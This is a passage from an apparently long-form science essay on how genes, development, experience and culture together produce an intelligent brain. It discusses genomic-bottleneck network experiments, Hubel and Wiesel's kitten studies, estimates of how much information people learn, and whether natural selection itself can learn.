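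Finally, a brain can use the same circuit many times. Zador points out that the visual and auditory cortices have quite similar wiring, and that neuroscientists have long suspected that the whole neocortex consists of variations on one basic circuit.

Barabási and Czégel (2021), in *Constructing graphs from genetic encodings*, use a simple notation that shows how much such rules can save. Suppose that each of five genes can be on (1) or off (0) in a neuron, and that there is one neuron for each of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations. An X means that a gene may be either on or off, and O means "connects to". One rule might be

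(101XX) O (110XX)

The left side matches four neurons, 10100, 10101, 10110 and 10111. The right side matches another four, 11000, 11001, 11010 and 11011. Each neuron in the first group connects to each in the second, which makes 16 connections.

Listing these connections one by one, at five bits for each end, would take 160 bits. The rule has ten positions, each 0, 1 or X, so it takes log₂ 3¹⁰, or about 16 bits. The saving grows quickly with the size of the network. With 20 genes there are about a million neurons, and a rule that mentions only three genes on each side takes about 63 bits and makes 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, connections.

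A rule can't distinguish between neurons that match on the genes it mentions. To connect one particular neuron to another, it would have to mention every gene on both sides, and then it would not reduce the information needed to specify the connection. Something also has to switch on the right genes in each neuron, and *Constructive connectomics* suggests that cell division does much of this. Closely related cells tend to have similar genes switched on and to stay near one another, so the cells' family tree produces gradients of gene activity that axons can follow.

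Barabási and Czégel need only four rules to wire a network of five layers, in which each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. But these rules don't specify the strengths of the connections, which mostly determine what such a network can do.

### The genomic bottleneck

Zador uses the term "genomic bottleneck" for the limit that a small genome puts on inherited wiring, and he suggests that this limit may be an advantage. A genome with room only for general rules can't preserve every detail that suited one ancestor, so the rules that survive may be useful in more situations. He cites a lungfish genome more than 40 times the size of ours as evidence that our genome didn't have to be so small. But even a genome that large would be about 15,000 times too small to list our synapses, so a mammal could hardly have escaped the bottleneck by acquiring more DNA.

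Zador and his colleagues tested the idea with artificial neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), a small network serves as the genome and a much larger one as the brain. Every unit in the large network has a label, such as a string of ten binary digits. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair produces the large network.

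The experimenters first trained the large network on a task for a while, then trained the small network to reproduce the large one's weights as closely as it could. Next they replaced the large network's weights with the small network's imperfect copies and started again, typically repeating this cycle 500 times. The large network's weights gradually became both good for the task and simple enough for the small network to generate.

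They then measured how well the large network performed with the weights from the small network, before any further training. The compression ratio is the number of weights and similar settings in the large network divided by the number in the small one.

| Task | Compression | Before further training | After ordinary training without compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
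| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Sorting colour photographs into ten categories | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |
| Sorting colour photographs into ten categories | 361-fold | 56% correct | 89% correct |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on both tasks. When the experimenters shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, the score fell to that level, so the small network had encoded which connections should be strong, not just how many.

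The method also worked for tasks in which a network learns from rewards. In the video game BeamRider, the large network played almost as well before any training as a fully trained one, even when compressed about 3,500-fold. The network for making a simulated cheetah run forward had only about 6,000 weights, and compressing it about fivefold gave nearly the full performance before training. Ordinary training often led the cheetah to tumble on its head or slide along on its back, which earned as much reward as running, but the compressed networks always made it run normally.

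If Zador is right, compressed wiring should also help with new tasks. Tests of this gave mixed results. Weights for recognising digits gave no advantage in recognising clothes, and a network that started with them learned a little more slowly than one that started with random weights. Shuvaev and colleagues suspect that both tasks were too simple to require any general knowledge of images.

Weights trained to sort photographs did help with reading house numbers. Transferring all the layers of the compressed network worked as well as transferring all the original weights, although the small network had 92 times fewer numbers. When only the first two layers were transferred, the compressed version learned faster than the original. Transferring the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights, presumably because those layers were specific to the photographs. When gravity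 was made 50 per cent stronger, the cheetah controlled by the compressed network also adapted much faster than the one controlled by the uncompressed network, whose odd ways of moving no longer worked.

The experiment therefore supports Zador's suggestion in some cases. Unlike evolution, though, each round copies what the large network has learned into the small one, as if parents could write their skills into their genes. Shuvaev and colleagues admit that this is biologically unrealistic, but they think the overall effect is similar to that of natural selection. The compression figures also leave out some information that people supplied, including the layout of the large network and, for the digit task, labels that encoded each input unit's position in the image. A real embryo has to produce both the layout and the labels.

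### Genes, noise and modules

*Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) uses a model closer to biology. One table records how strongly each neuron expresses each gene, and another records how strongly each pair of genes promotes or prevents a connection. Multiplying the tables gives the connection weights. Training changes the tables and never adjusts the weights directly.

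The model achieved little compression when each neuron had its own entries in the table. In a later version, the experimenters laid the neurons out on a grid and gave each gene a centre of activity. The gene's expression faded with distance from that centre, as in a chemical gradient. About 150 numbers describing the genes and their interactions then specified a network with about 620,000 weights, a compression of about 4,000-fold. The network recognised more than 80 per cent of handwritten digits before any further training.

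But they also tried building the weights by combining a few random patterns, a method with no biology in it, and it did about as well on this network. The result may therefore be better evidence of how few numbers it takes to recognise digits than of how well genes specify brains. The model has stronger support from the worm *C. elegans*, where an earlier form of it predicted rules behind some of the connections, so even an animal with enough DNA to list its connections may grow them by rule.

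All these models produce the same network every time from the same genome. Real development is partly random, and genetically identical animals that grow up in the same conditions have different brains. Lachi and colleagues modeled this randomness by sorting neurons into types. For each pair of types, the genome specifies only an average weight and how much the weights vary, and each individual gets its own random draw of weights.

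The random version was worse than the earlier one at recognising digits and photographs when there was little compression, but better when there was a lot. Lachi and colleagues also made 100 networks from the same genome to control a simulated four-legged creature, then tested them in a body with longer legs. Some did much better than others in the new body, and these weren't always the best in the old one. A varied population like this is more likely to include a few individuals that can cope when conditions change. However, the random networks' performance fell sharply when there were fewer than about 16 types.

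In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built a network from copies of one group of neurons, called a module, and used a second, small network to generate the connections from each copy to the next. One task was to tell whether the last few digits in a stream of zeros and ones included an odd number of ones. The small network hardly needed to grow as the task got longer, whereas training the connections directly required a new set of weights for each copy. When the modules were small, networks with generated connections also withstood random damage to those connections better than directly trained networks did. But some of the small networks took a long time to start learning, depending on their random starting weights. Hamidi and colleagues didn't use simulated evolution, so they haven't shown that selection could produce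 such small networks.

### Program, compressed model or growth

Biologists have long disagreed about how to describe what the genome contains. No stretch of DNA corresponds to a particular part of the brain, so the common comparison to a blueprint, in which each part corresponds to a part of the building, doesn't fit. In 1961 Ernst Mayr, and separately François Jacob and Jacques Monod, compared the genome to a program instead. Jacob and Monod had studied how bacteria switch genes on and off. The gut bacterium *E. coli*, for example, makes the proteins for digesting lactose only if lactose is present and glucose is absent, much as a program carries out an instruction only if two conditions are true.

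In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) accept that development follows a regular series of steps but doubt that the genome contains a matching series of instructions. Most genes are not simply on or off, and their activity fluctuates at random. Most traits depend on many genes, and most genetic differences affect many traits.

They think the genome is more like a generative model, a compressed representation from which a system can produce new examples of something. One kind of artificial neural network learns to compress pictures of horses into a layer with very few units and then rebuild them. The layer is too small to hold whole pictures, so the network has to represent what horses have in common, and it can then produce pictures of horses that never existed. In the analogy, evolution does the compressing, the genome is the small layer, and the growing embryo does the rebuilding.

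This helps to explain how breeders can change one trait without changing all the others, even though the genes involved affect many traits. In some artificial networks that generate faces, no single number in the narrow layer stands for age or facial hair, but adjusting certain combinations of numbers changes one without changing the other. Combinations of genes may work similarly.

The analogy fits less well with how the model arises. The artificial network learns by comparing each rebuilt picture with the original, while evolution has no original animal to copy and keeps whatever survives. As it develops, an embryo also builds the machinery that reads its genome. Mitchell and Cheney point out that the genome doesn't have to encode the physics of folding proteins or stretching membranes, and that a fertilised egg already contains the proteins that begin the process. They allow that the genome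 and the egg together might be better described as the generative model.

Supporters of developmental systems theory go further and treat the genome as just one of the resources an embryo uses, along with the egg, its surroundings and, in some species, culture. Mitchell and Cheney find this too vague to be useful. In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, the neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger argues more specifically that we shouldn't look for the brain in the genome, because the information in a brain has to unfold through growth, which takes time and energy. In his description, quoted in TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021), active genes at each step make products that change which genes will be active next, and some steps are possible only once. So nobody could work out the finished brain from the genome without going through the steps.

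Growth of this kind can produce working circuits, at least in simulations. In *Developmental Self-Construction and -Configuration of Functional Neocortical Neuronal Networks*, Bauer, Zubler and colleagues (2014) started with one simulated cell and a simplified set of interacting genes. The cell divided, and its descendants specialised, moved into place and grew connections. They formed a circuit in which the most active neurons suppress the others, which is useful for choosing between alternatives.

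Hiesinger's further claim that there are no shortcuts is harder to establish. The small network of Shuvaev and colleagues produces a working large network directly, without any growth. He could reply that training the small network took a long time and that a real brain is far more complicated. A middle position is that some features of a system can be predictable even if its details are not. For example, biologists can predict that a human embryo will develop a visual cortex at the back of the brain without tracing every cell division.

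An egg can't reason, whether or not "program" is the right description of the genome. An opponent of the argument from development might prefer that word because it suggests that the egg already contains the adult's intelligence in coded form. But having a coded description of an ability is different from having the ability, which is why a printout of a chess program can't play chess.

### Whether a small genome means a simple brain

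In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that the brain is simpler than it looks. He estimated that the genome's roughly 800 million bytes would compress to about 50 million, and that about half of these concern the brain. He compared that half to a million lines of computer code. He expected people to understand the brain's basic principles within about two decades.

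The biologist P. Z. Myers replied on his blog, Pharyngula, that the design of the brain is not in the genome. Genes specify proteins, which fold into complicated shapes and interact with many other proteins, in cells that respond to their neighbours. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out how the brain works from its DNA. He meant to do that by studying brains, and had used the genome only to estimate how much information the brain's design contains.

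Kurzweil's figure of 50 million bytes is close to the 64 to 83 megabytes that selection seems to maintain, but the match is partly luck, since ordinary compression shortens a human genome by only about a fifth. His argument also has a mathematical basis in the limit on Kolmogorov complexity, which *Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size"* uses to argue that the brain must be many orders of magnitude less complex than a full list of its connections suggests.

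But the limit applies to everything that goes into a brain, including chance and experience. If chance settled one bit for each synapse, it would add 10¹⁴ bits, or about 16,000 times the capacity of the genome. A particular brain can therefore be far more complex, in this sense, than the genome it grew from. Kurzweil could fairly reply that most of this is noise, and that he was interested in the design shared by all healthy human brains. Even that design depends partly on the egg and on conditions that nearly all children share, but the genome must account for much of it. He was also right that much of the brain is repetitive. About four-fifths of our neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, where a few cell types repeat the same pattern.

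His argument fails because a brain with a short description isn't necessarily easy to understand. A few lines of code can take an enormous amount of computing to run and produce results that nobody foresaw. The genome is also short only because it doesn't have to describe the many things that physics and the cell do. If someone had a million lines of code for an unknown computer, and no manual, the program's shortness wouldn't be enough to let them work out what it did.

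One of Myers's examples has become weaker since 2010. He pointed out that nobody could reliably calculate how a protein folds, and a program called AlphaFold can now predict the shapes of most proteins well. But AlphaFold learned from a large collection of shapes that people had already measured, so it needed much more than gene sequences. Learning from measured shapes is close to Kurzweil's own plan of studying the finished product, and it doesn't support the idea that a short genome makes the product simple.

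Genome size is a poor guide to what a brain can do. A mouse has nearly as much DNA as a human, but a human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons. A lungfish can have forty times as much DNA as a human, but its brain is not more complicated than ours.

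## How a fertilised egg becomes a thinking adult

Besides genes, it takes the rest of the egg, a womb, about twenty years of experience, and other people to produce an adult who can reason. Someone who rejects the argument from development could suspect that any of these supplied the intelligence, so we need to know what each contributes.

### From one cell to a brain

For its first two or three days, a human embryo hardly uses its own genes. It depends on what its mother put into the egg, including proteins, mitochondria that provide energy, and RNA, the working copies of genes. The embryo's own genes take over when it has four to eight cells. We can store a genome in a computer file, but nobody can grow an animal from it without a cell to put it in.

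All the embryo's cells inherit the same genome, so they become different mainly because they receive different signals from their surroundings. In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold moved a small piece of tissue from one newt embryo to the belly side of another. The second embryo began to grow an extra nervous system there, largely from its own cells, which would otherwise have become part of the belly.

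A human nervous system starts in the third week as a flat sheet of cells, which rolls up into a tube by the end of the fourth. The womb provides food, oxygen and warmth, none of which contains instructions for building a brain, but the brain may not form properly if something is missing. In 1991 the British Medical Research Council reported a trial of the vitamin folic acid in women with a previous pregnancy in which the tube had failed to close. The vitamin prevented about 72 per cent of further cases.

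Cells lining the neural tube then produce neurons. If every cell divided in each round, 37 rounds would turn one cell into more than 86 billion. The neurons of the neocortex move towards its surface along the fibres of supporting cells, and each new group passes the previous one, so the layers form from the inside out. Mice that lack a protein called reelin have these layers in roughly the reverse order. The gene for reelin affects where all these neurons stop without specifying a position for any particular one.

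Neurons in the retina begin to signal before the retina can respond to light. In 1991 Markus Meister and colleagues recorded from the retinas of newborn ferrets and unborn cats at this stage and found bursts of activity spreading across them in waves. Neighbouring cells fire together in a wave, and connections between neurons that fire together tend to become stronger. This helps the brain's wiring preserve the order of the points in the eye and separate the signals from the two eyes. When Anna Penn and colleagues blocked the waves in young ferrets with a drug, the connections from the two eyes failed to separate. The waves contain no information about the outside world, so the developing animal in effect generates its own training signals.

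The brain also makes more synapses than it keeps. Peter Huttenlocher counted synapses in the visual cortex of people who had died at different ages. He found the most at about eight months after birth, and about 40 per cent fewer by age eleven. Which synapses survive depends partly on how much the neurons use them. The genome can therefore produce too many connections, and activity then helps determine which ones last.

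### Kittens with one eye closed

The neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed in the 1960s how much the development of vision depends on experience. In a normal cat, about four-fifths of the neurons in the main visual area of the cortex respond to both eyes. Hubel and Wiesel sewed one eye of newborn kittens shut for two or three months, then opened it and recorded from single neurons. Of 84 neurons, only one responded to the eye that had been closed. The kittens were practically blind in that eye, although it was healthy. Closing an adult cat's eye for as long had no such effect, but closing a kitten's eye for just three or four days at four or five weeks old caused damage.

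Much of the circuit for vision forms before a kitten can see, and experience then preserves or removes parts of it. Hubel and Wiesel found that some neurons in kittens that had never seen anything already responded to lines at particular angles, much as they do in adults. When they closed both eyes in other kittens, many more neurons still responded than they had expected. In the earlier experiment, where they closed only one eye, that eye had evidently lost a competition with the open one.

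An experience can rearrange many synapses but contain very little information. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give the example of kittens that other researchers raised among vertical stripes. The kittens could tilt their heads, so they saw lines within about 20 degrees of vertical, a range of 40 degrees out of a possible 180. If their brains adapted perfectly, they learned log₂(180/40), or about two bits. By the same reasoning, the kittens with one closed eye learned at most about one bit, which was which eye worked.

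### Chicks and faces

To find out what an animal can do without experience, researchers have to control everything it sees from the start. According to *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, they can't do this with newborn monkeys, rats or pigeons, which need a parent and would see it. Chicks can walk on their first day and grow up without a caregiver.

In an experiment that Justin Wood published in 2013, chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week in a chamber where the only object was an animation on a screen, shown from a limited range of angles. Chicks become attached to the first prominent object they see, a process called imprinting, so Wood could test recognition by showing two objects and recording which one each chick stayed near. The chicks usually recognised their object from new angles.

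A week with one object is little experience, but it has to be the right kind for a chick to learn to recognise the object. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (Wood and Wood, 2024) describes raising some chicks with objects that had normal surfaces and others with line drawings of the same objects. The first group learned to recognise their objects from familiar and new angles, and the second group did not. However, a chick that recognised its object but didn't care about it would also fail the test.

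Some animals prefer things they have never experienced. In 1975 Carolyn Goren and colleagues moved head-shaped boards past 40 babies, half of them less than ten minutes old. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a board with a face drawn on it than one with the features scrambled. The babies may already have seen a nurse's face, but *Face detection mechanisms* reports a similar preference in newly hatched chicks and tortoises that had never seen a face.

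This doesn't mean that babies are born knowing what a face is, because they also prefer triangles with the wide side at the top, which resemble two eyes above a mouth. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* says that the preference for these triangles is gone by three months, while a preference for real faces remains. But most of the studies reviewed in *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* found no preference for still pictures of faces between one and three months, and a consistent one only after three and a half months. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* adds that contrast and brightness also affect what newborns look at, which makes it hard to isolate a response to faces.

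A newborn's preference for faces probably comes from older parts of the brain below the cortex. According to *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows Newborns' Looking Preferences*, this preference makes babies look at faces, and that experience helps the cortex develop areas that can tell one person from another. In *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024) scanned the brains of 65 babies and found face-selective responses in the cortex within the first year. But the youngest baby was more than two months old and had seen plenty of faces, so the scans can't show that the cortex responds to faces without experience.

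### How much learning adds

Our most detailed estimate of how much information people learn is for language. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated how many bits it takes to distinguish what an English speaker knows from the alternatives a learner might have supposed.

| What the speaker knows | How they counted it | Best guess in bits | Range in bits |
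|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds at 15 bits each | 750 | 375 to 1,500 |
| Forms of words | 40,000 words and idioms at 10 bits each | 400,000 | 200,000 to 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 40,000 meanings at 300 bits each | 12 million | 554,000 to 40 million |
| How common words are | 40,000 words at 2 bits each | 80,000 | 40,000 to 120,000 |
| Grammar | The right structure for each of 111 varied sentences | 697 | 134 to 1,394 |

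The total is about 12.5 million bits (1.5 megabytes), or about 1,900 bits a day for 18 years. The figure for word frequency comes from an experiment in which 251 people judged which of two words was more common. They were right 76.6 per cent of the time, the accuracy expected if they sorted words into about four levels of frequency, or two bits per word.

Almost all of the total comes from the figure for meanings, which is the least certain. Mollica and Piantadosi treat each meaning as a region in a space with 300 dimensions, and estimate from the distances between words that a meaning takes about one bit per dimension. Their lower figure assumes that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to match them to words. There are 40,000 choices for the first word, 39,999 for the second and so on, so specifying the right matching takes about 554,000 bits. *How much information is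 in a language?* praises the question but finds the assumptions unconvincing. The assumptions are rough, but even the highest total is only about 5 megabytes.

People learn much more than language. To estimate the most that anyone could take in, Zheng and Meister measured how quickly people use information when they type, play video games or memorise cards. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second. Tommy Cherry, who solves Rubik's cubes blindfolded, inspected one for 5.5 seconds before a record-breaking attempt. Specifying one arrangement of the cube takes about 65 bits, so he took in nearly 12 bits a second. Most of the other tasks gave rates between 5 and 50 bits a second.

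At 10 bits a second, a person awake for 16 hours a day would take in about 4.2 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, over twenty years. That is several times more than the 64 to 83 megabytes of the genome that selection seems to maintain. But it is probably far more than people retain, because they don't keep all the information they use. A typist, for example, doesn't remember every page she has copied. At this rate, it would take just over three minutes to take in what a person learns of a language in an average day.

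It could also be too low, because it leaves out what we do without thinking. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals we use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", although he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, says that the measure counts decisions, such as which face of the cube to turn, but not the fine finger control that carries them out. Learning the piano involves a lot of this control, fitted to the player's own hands.

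Zheng and Meister reply that nobody has explained how unconscious learning could get past the limit, and that learning like that of the striped kittens adds only a few bits. This is reasonable for simple facts about what the world looks like, which are much the same across the visual field, but less convincing for skills. Nobody has measured how many bits it takes to learn to walk, so we don't know whether the half gigabyte is an upper limit.

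### How genes can affect concepts that do not exist yet

Most adult concepts form only after years of experience, so it is unclear how genes could affect what we do with them. Alexander Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes can't directly make us afraid of death. To do so, they would have to build a circuit that responds whenever we think about death. But the brain learns that concept, and nothing fixes in advance which neurons will represent it. Turner compares this to engineers trying to make an artificial network value trees when they can't know before training which part of it will represent trees.

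Turner doubts that concepts form in places predictable enough for genes to connect circuits to them. People born blind use their brains very differently from sighted people, but still care about others. If caring depended on a circuit connected to wherever sighted people represent other people, those born blind should not care about others. He thinks genes can build detectors for things that reach the senses in a predictable way, such as a simple pattern on the retina, and can set up general systems for learning and reward. He put the chance that genes directly reach several of the more interesting concepts at about 3 per cent.

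In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Steven Byrnes proposes how genes could influence such concepts indirectly. He divides the brain into a large part that learns and a small part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that contains inborn reactions and steers the learning. In *Two subsystems*, he says the learning part makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain and learns "from scratch". This is consistent with the finding that the kittens' neurons responded to lines before the kittens had seen any, because the waves in their retinas could already have given the cortex something to learn from.

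Byrnes's simplest example is imprinting in geese. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude detector responds to anything roughly like a mother, including a boot or a box. Whenever it responds, it trains a second circuit to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at. The training stops at the end of this period, and the second circuit can recognise that goose or object for life. Because the circuit's output goes to a fixed place, genes can connect it to a reward for staying close without encoding what the mother looks like.

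Fear of strangers might work similarly. An inborn circuit detects an adult and makes the baby afraid, unless the learning part of the brain predicts comfort. If the adult is kind, that part learns to predict comfort and the fear goes away. Byrnes presents both examples as sketches of how such instincts could work, not as established biology, but the first has some independent support. Gabriel Horn had already explained imprinting in chicks by an inborn preference and a separate learning process. *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* finds infants' response to faces consistent with his theory.

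Turner accepts that imprinting works this way, because an animal can see its mother. He is less sure about abstract concepts, and asks what crude signal could reliably indicate that one is being cheated. Byrnes suggests that the brain could use its own feelings. Seeing someone punched in the stomach activates some of the same neurons as being punched, so it produces a faint urge to cringe. An inborn circuit could use that signal without recognising the other person's situation. This might work for pain, envy and pride, but it doesn't obviously work for cheating, which can happen without visible signs of feeling.

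Even if Byrnes is only partly right, a small amount of inherited machinery can affect a large amount of learning. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing our inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

### Other people

Much of what a child learns comes from people who already know it. Culture may also affect how people see. A reader of Turner's post cites a 1966 comparison of 16 societies by Marshall Segall and colleagues. They used an illusion in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. American students saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari were not fooled. Segall's group suggested that people learn the illusion by growing up among square corners. But in 2015 Tapan Gandhi and colleagues tested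 nine children in India soon after surgery gave them sight, and the children saw the illusion. So the difference between societies may have another cause.

Culture supplies language, arithmetic and most of science, which gives some support to the objection that an adult's additional intelligence comes from parents and teachers. But experiments with apes suggest that teaching can't be the whole explanation, because it works only on a brain that can use it. Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home from infancy in the 1940s and 1950s, and tried hard to teach her to speak, but she learned only about four words. Speech may have been an unfair test, since a chimpanzee's mouth and throat are not well suited to it, but later apes that learned signs or symbols also fell far short of an ordinary child.

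Learners can also go beyond their teachers. Deaf children in Nicaragua had no shared sign language until new schools brought many of them together in the late 1970s. The first pupils developed one from the gestures they had used at home, and later pupils learned it from them. In 2004 Ann Senghas and colleagues reported that the later pupils had made the language more systematic, adding a structure that was largely missing from what they were taught. To describe something rolling downhill, the later pupils tended to use one sign for rolling and another for going down, while the first pupils more often combined both in a single gesture, as hearing Nicaraguans did.

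Wood's chicks learned to recognise an object from new angles while alone with a screen. This is a modest ability, but the egg didn't have it, and no intelligent animal taught it to them after the egg was laid.

### Whether the intelligence was already in the egg

The oldest objection to the argument from development is that nothing new appears, because the adult was in the egg all along. Some seventeenth-century naturalists thought the egg or sperm contained a tiny, complete person. In 1891 Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a whole larva. Identical twins form in a similar way. If an egg contained one finished person, or a fixed quantity of adult intelligence, it would be hard to explain how it could become two people, each as intelligent as anyone else.

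A fertilised egg is potentially intelligent in the sense that it can grow into an intelligent adult. A more careful opponent would raise this as an objection, but it is consistent with the argument, because the first premise is about what an egg can do as an egg, not what it might do later. If the potential to develop an ability counted as having it, Newton would have been as good at mathematics when he was a fertilised egg as he was when he wrote the *Principia*.

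A human egg and a chimpanzee egg look much alike and need similar wombs, but only the human egg can grow into someone who learns algebra. The human egg must therefore contain something that makes the difference, even if that isn't intelligence, and we then have to ask where the egg got it.

Natural selection shaped the egg's proteins, the signals between its cells and the rules for pruning neural connections, over many generations in which embryos that developed badly left no descendants. The argument from development therefore depends on the argument from evolution to explain where these mechanisms came from, as does Philo's case for generation.

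Development also usually brings offspring to about their parents' level of intelligence. A hen's egg becomes a bird about as clever as the hen, and most children become adults about as clever as their parents. The argument from development alone shows that intelligence can arise from something much less intelligent. It doesn't show that there can be more intelligence in the world than ever before, which only a change over many generations can show.

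Development is easier to study than the evolution of human intelligence, which happened only once and which nobody observed. About 130 million children are born every year, and scientists can follow each stage of development, change one condition, and see what happens. They have found no stage at which intelligence has to enter from outside, although they can't yet explain every step.

It also makes the evolution of human intelligence easier to understand, because selection never had to specify an adult mind. By the lowest estimates of how fast selection works, our ancestors' genomes may have gained only about 30 kilobytes of information since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees. If Mollica and Piantadosi are right, a child gains about fifty times as much just by learning to speak.

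## Whether natural selection and cells are themselves intelligent

Both arguments assume that the process is less intelligent than its product. Most people who use them think this is obvious because neither natural selection nor an egg has a brain. But if intelligence is the ability to reach goals in many unfamiliar situations, something without a brain might still have it. Biologists like to quote the chemist Leslie Orgel's rule that evolution is cleverer than you are. Natural selection has made living cells and brains, and nobody has built even a cell from simple chemicals. Chemists who can't design the enzyme they want sometimes breed it by mutating an existing one and keeping the versions that work best.

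### Gene networks that learn

The computer scientist Richard Watson has done the most to develop Orgel's joke into a theory. In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue that evolution can use past experience much as a learning system does, and that this might explain its "apparently intelligent designs". This is a more ambitious claim than that selection preserves what worked before, because a good learner also copes with new cases.

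The mechanism depends on genes switching one another on and off through the proteins they make. They therefore form a network, as neurons do, and mutations can strengthen or weaken its links. If selection repeatedly favours two traits together, it will also favour a mutation that links their genes, so that one tends to switch on the other, because offspring with the link are more likely to have both traits. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) compares this with Hebbian learning, in which the connection between two neurons strengthens when both are active at once.

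The links then change what later mutations do. In his World Economic Forum article, Watson gives the example of an animal's legs. If front and back legs vary separately, a species that would benefit from being taller needs several mutations, and an animal with only some of them may be worse off than one with none. If the legs are already linked, one mutation can lengthen them all. *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity* reports simulations in which mutations came to affect two traits together when the best values of those traits had changed together, but not when they had changed independently.

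None of this requires foresight. Watson and colleagues point out that a link can't form because of a benefit that hasn't happened yet. The link has to be useful, or at least harmless, when it first appears, and it will help later only if the new conditions resemble the old ones in relevant ways.

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested the idea with simulated organisms that looked a little like insects. Each had four features, such as front wings or a tail, that could be present or absent. That allows 16 combinations, but the experimenters disregarded exact opposites, which left eight forms. The population evolved in three environments in turn, each favouring a different one of the eight. The environment changed every 20,000 generations over a run of nine million. The experimenters then started the evolved gene networks from random levels of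 gene activity and recorded which forms developed.

When links between genes did not reduce fitness, the networks mostly produced the three old forms. At first they also became better suited to the other five environments, but they then got worse at them as they fitted the three old environments too closely. When each link slightly reduced fitness, selection favoured networks with few links, and these produced all eight forms. When each link reduced fitness too much, the networks learned nothing.

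How often the environment changed also mattered. When it changed every two generations, the networks settled on a single compromise that was not ideal for any of the three environments. With four million generations between changes, they learned only the first form.

Five of the eight forms were new, so the networks had generalised. But each new form combined features that selection had already favoured separately, and the experimenters had chosen a family of environments in which such combinations would be useful. If the next environment had required a fifth feature, the earlier environments would not have prepared the networks for it. *How to fit in*, a similar study of simulated cells, found that cells could sometimes, but not always, respond well to conditions their ancestors had never met.

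Watson and colleagues say that even particles joined by springs will learn in this way if the springs weaken slightly under stress, because the springs gradually take on the pattern of the forces acting on them. *Evolution by natural induction* (2025), which Watson wrote with the biologist Michael Levin and the philosopher Tim Lewens, argues that networks of genes, chemical reactions or species could become better adapted by the same process without any selection. In some cases, selection might only preserve adaptations that had already arisen in this way. If so, natural selection explains less of adaptation than biologists usually think, but the rest would be explained by a process simple enough to occur in a set of springs.

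### What selection can and cannot learn

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant had already asked how good a learner natural selection could be. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, describes an organism's surroundings by *n* conditions, each of which is either +1 or −1. A condition might be whether a certain protein is present in a cell. An ideal function *f* gives the best response, also +1 or −1, to every combination *x* of conditions, and the organism's own circuit gives the response *r*. The circuit's performance is

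Perf(r) = Σ f(x) · r(x) · D(x)

where D(x) is how often the combination x occurs. A perfect circuit scores 1, and one that is right half the time scores 0. Selection can compare mutants only by their total scores. It can't use the details of the occasions on which they went wrong.

Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if selection can almost certainly get as close as we like to any function in the class, from any starting point, with a realistic population size and number of generations. Both may grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*².

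One evolvable class consists of rules that require several things to be true at once. Suppose it is best for a cell to make a protein only when proteins 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and that all combinations of proteins are equally common. A circuit that always makes the protein is wrong seven-eighths of the time. If a mutation makes it wait for protein 4, which is irrelevant, it is wrong only half the time, because it makes the protein less often. Replacing protein 4 with protein 1 reduces the errors to three-eighths, adding protein 2 reduces them to one-eighth, and adding protein 3 removes them. Every step is an improvement, so selection can find the rule without luck.

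Valiant proved that parity rules are not evolvable. Under one such rule, a lamp is connected to some of a hundred switches and is on if an odd number of the connected switches are up. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of connected switches. If the switches are set at random, any two different sets give the same prediction exactly half the time. A guess that is wrong about one switch therefore has a correlation of 0 with the lamp's behavior, as does a guess that is wrong about fifty, so selection cannot favor the closer guess. Guesses of other kinds hardly help, because no rule can have a correlation of 0.01 or more with more than 10,000 of the 10³⁰ possibilities.

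Someone who writes down the position of every switch and whether the lamp is on can solve the problem easily. Each observation gives one equation, and just over a hundred random observations are usually enough to work out which switches matter. She has the same evidence as selection, but she can look at individual observations, while selection acts only on a total.

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that selection in Valiant's model can learn exactly what a learner could by proposing functions and being told only how well each one correlates with the ideal (summarised in Kanade 2011, *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*). Such a learner is like a student who can retake an exam many times but never sees which answers were wrong. The equivalence assumes the most suitable possible system of genes and mutations, and there is no guarantee that DNA is such a system.

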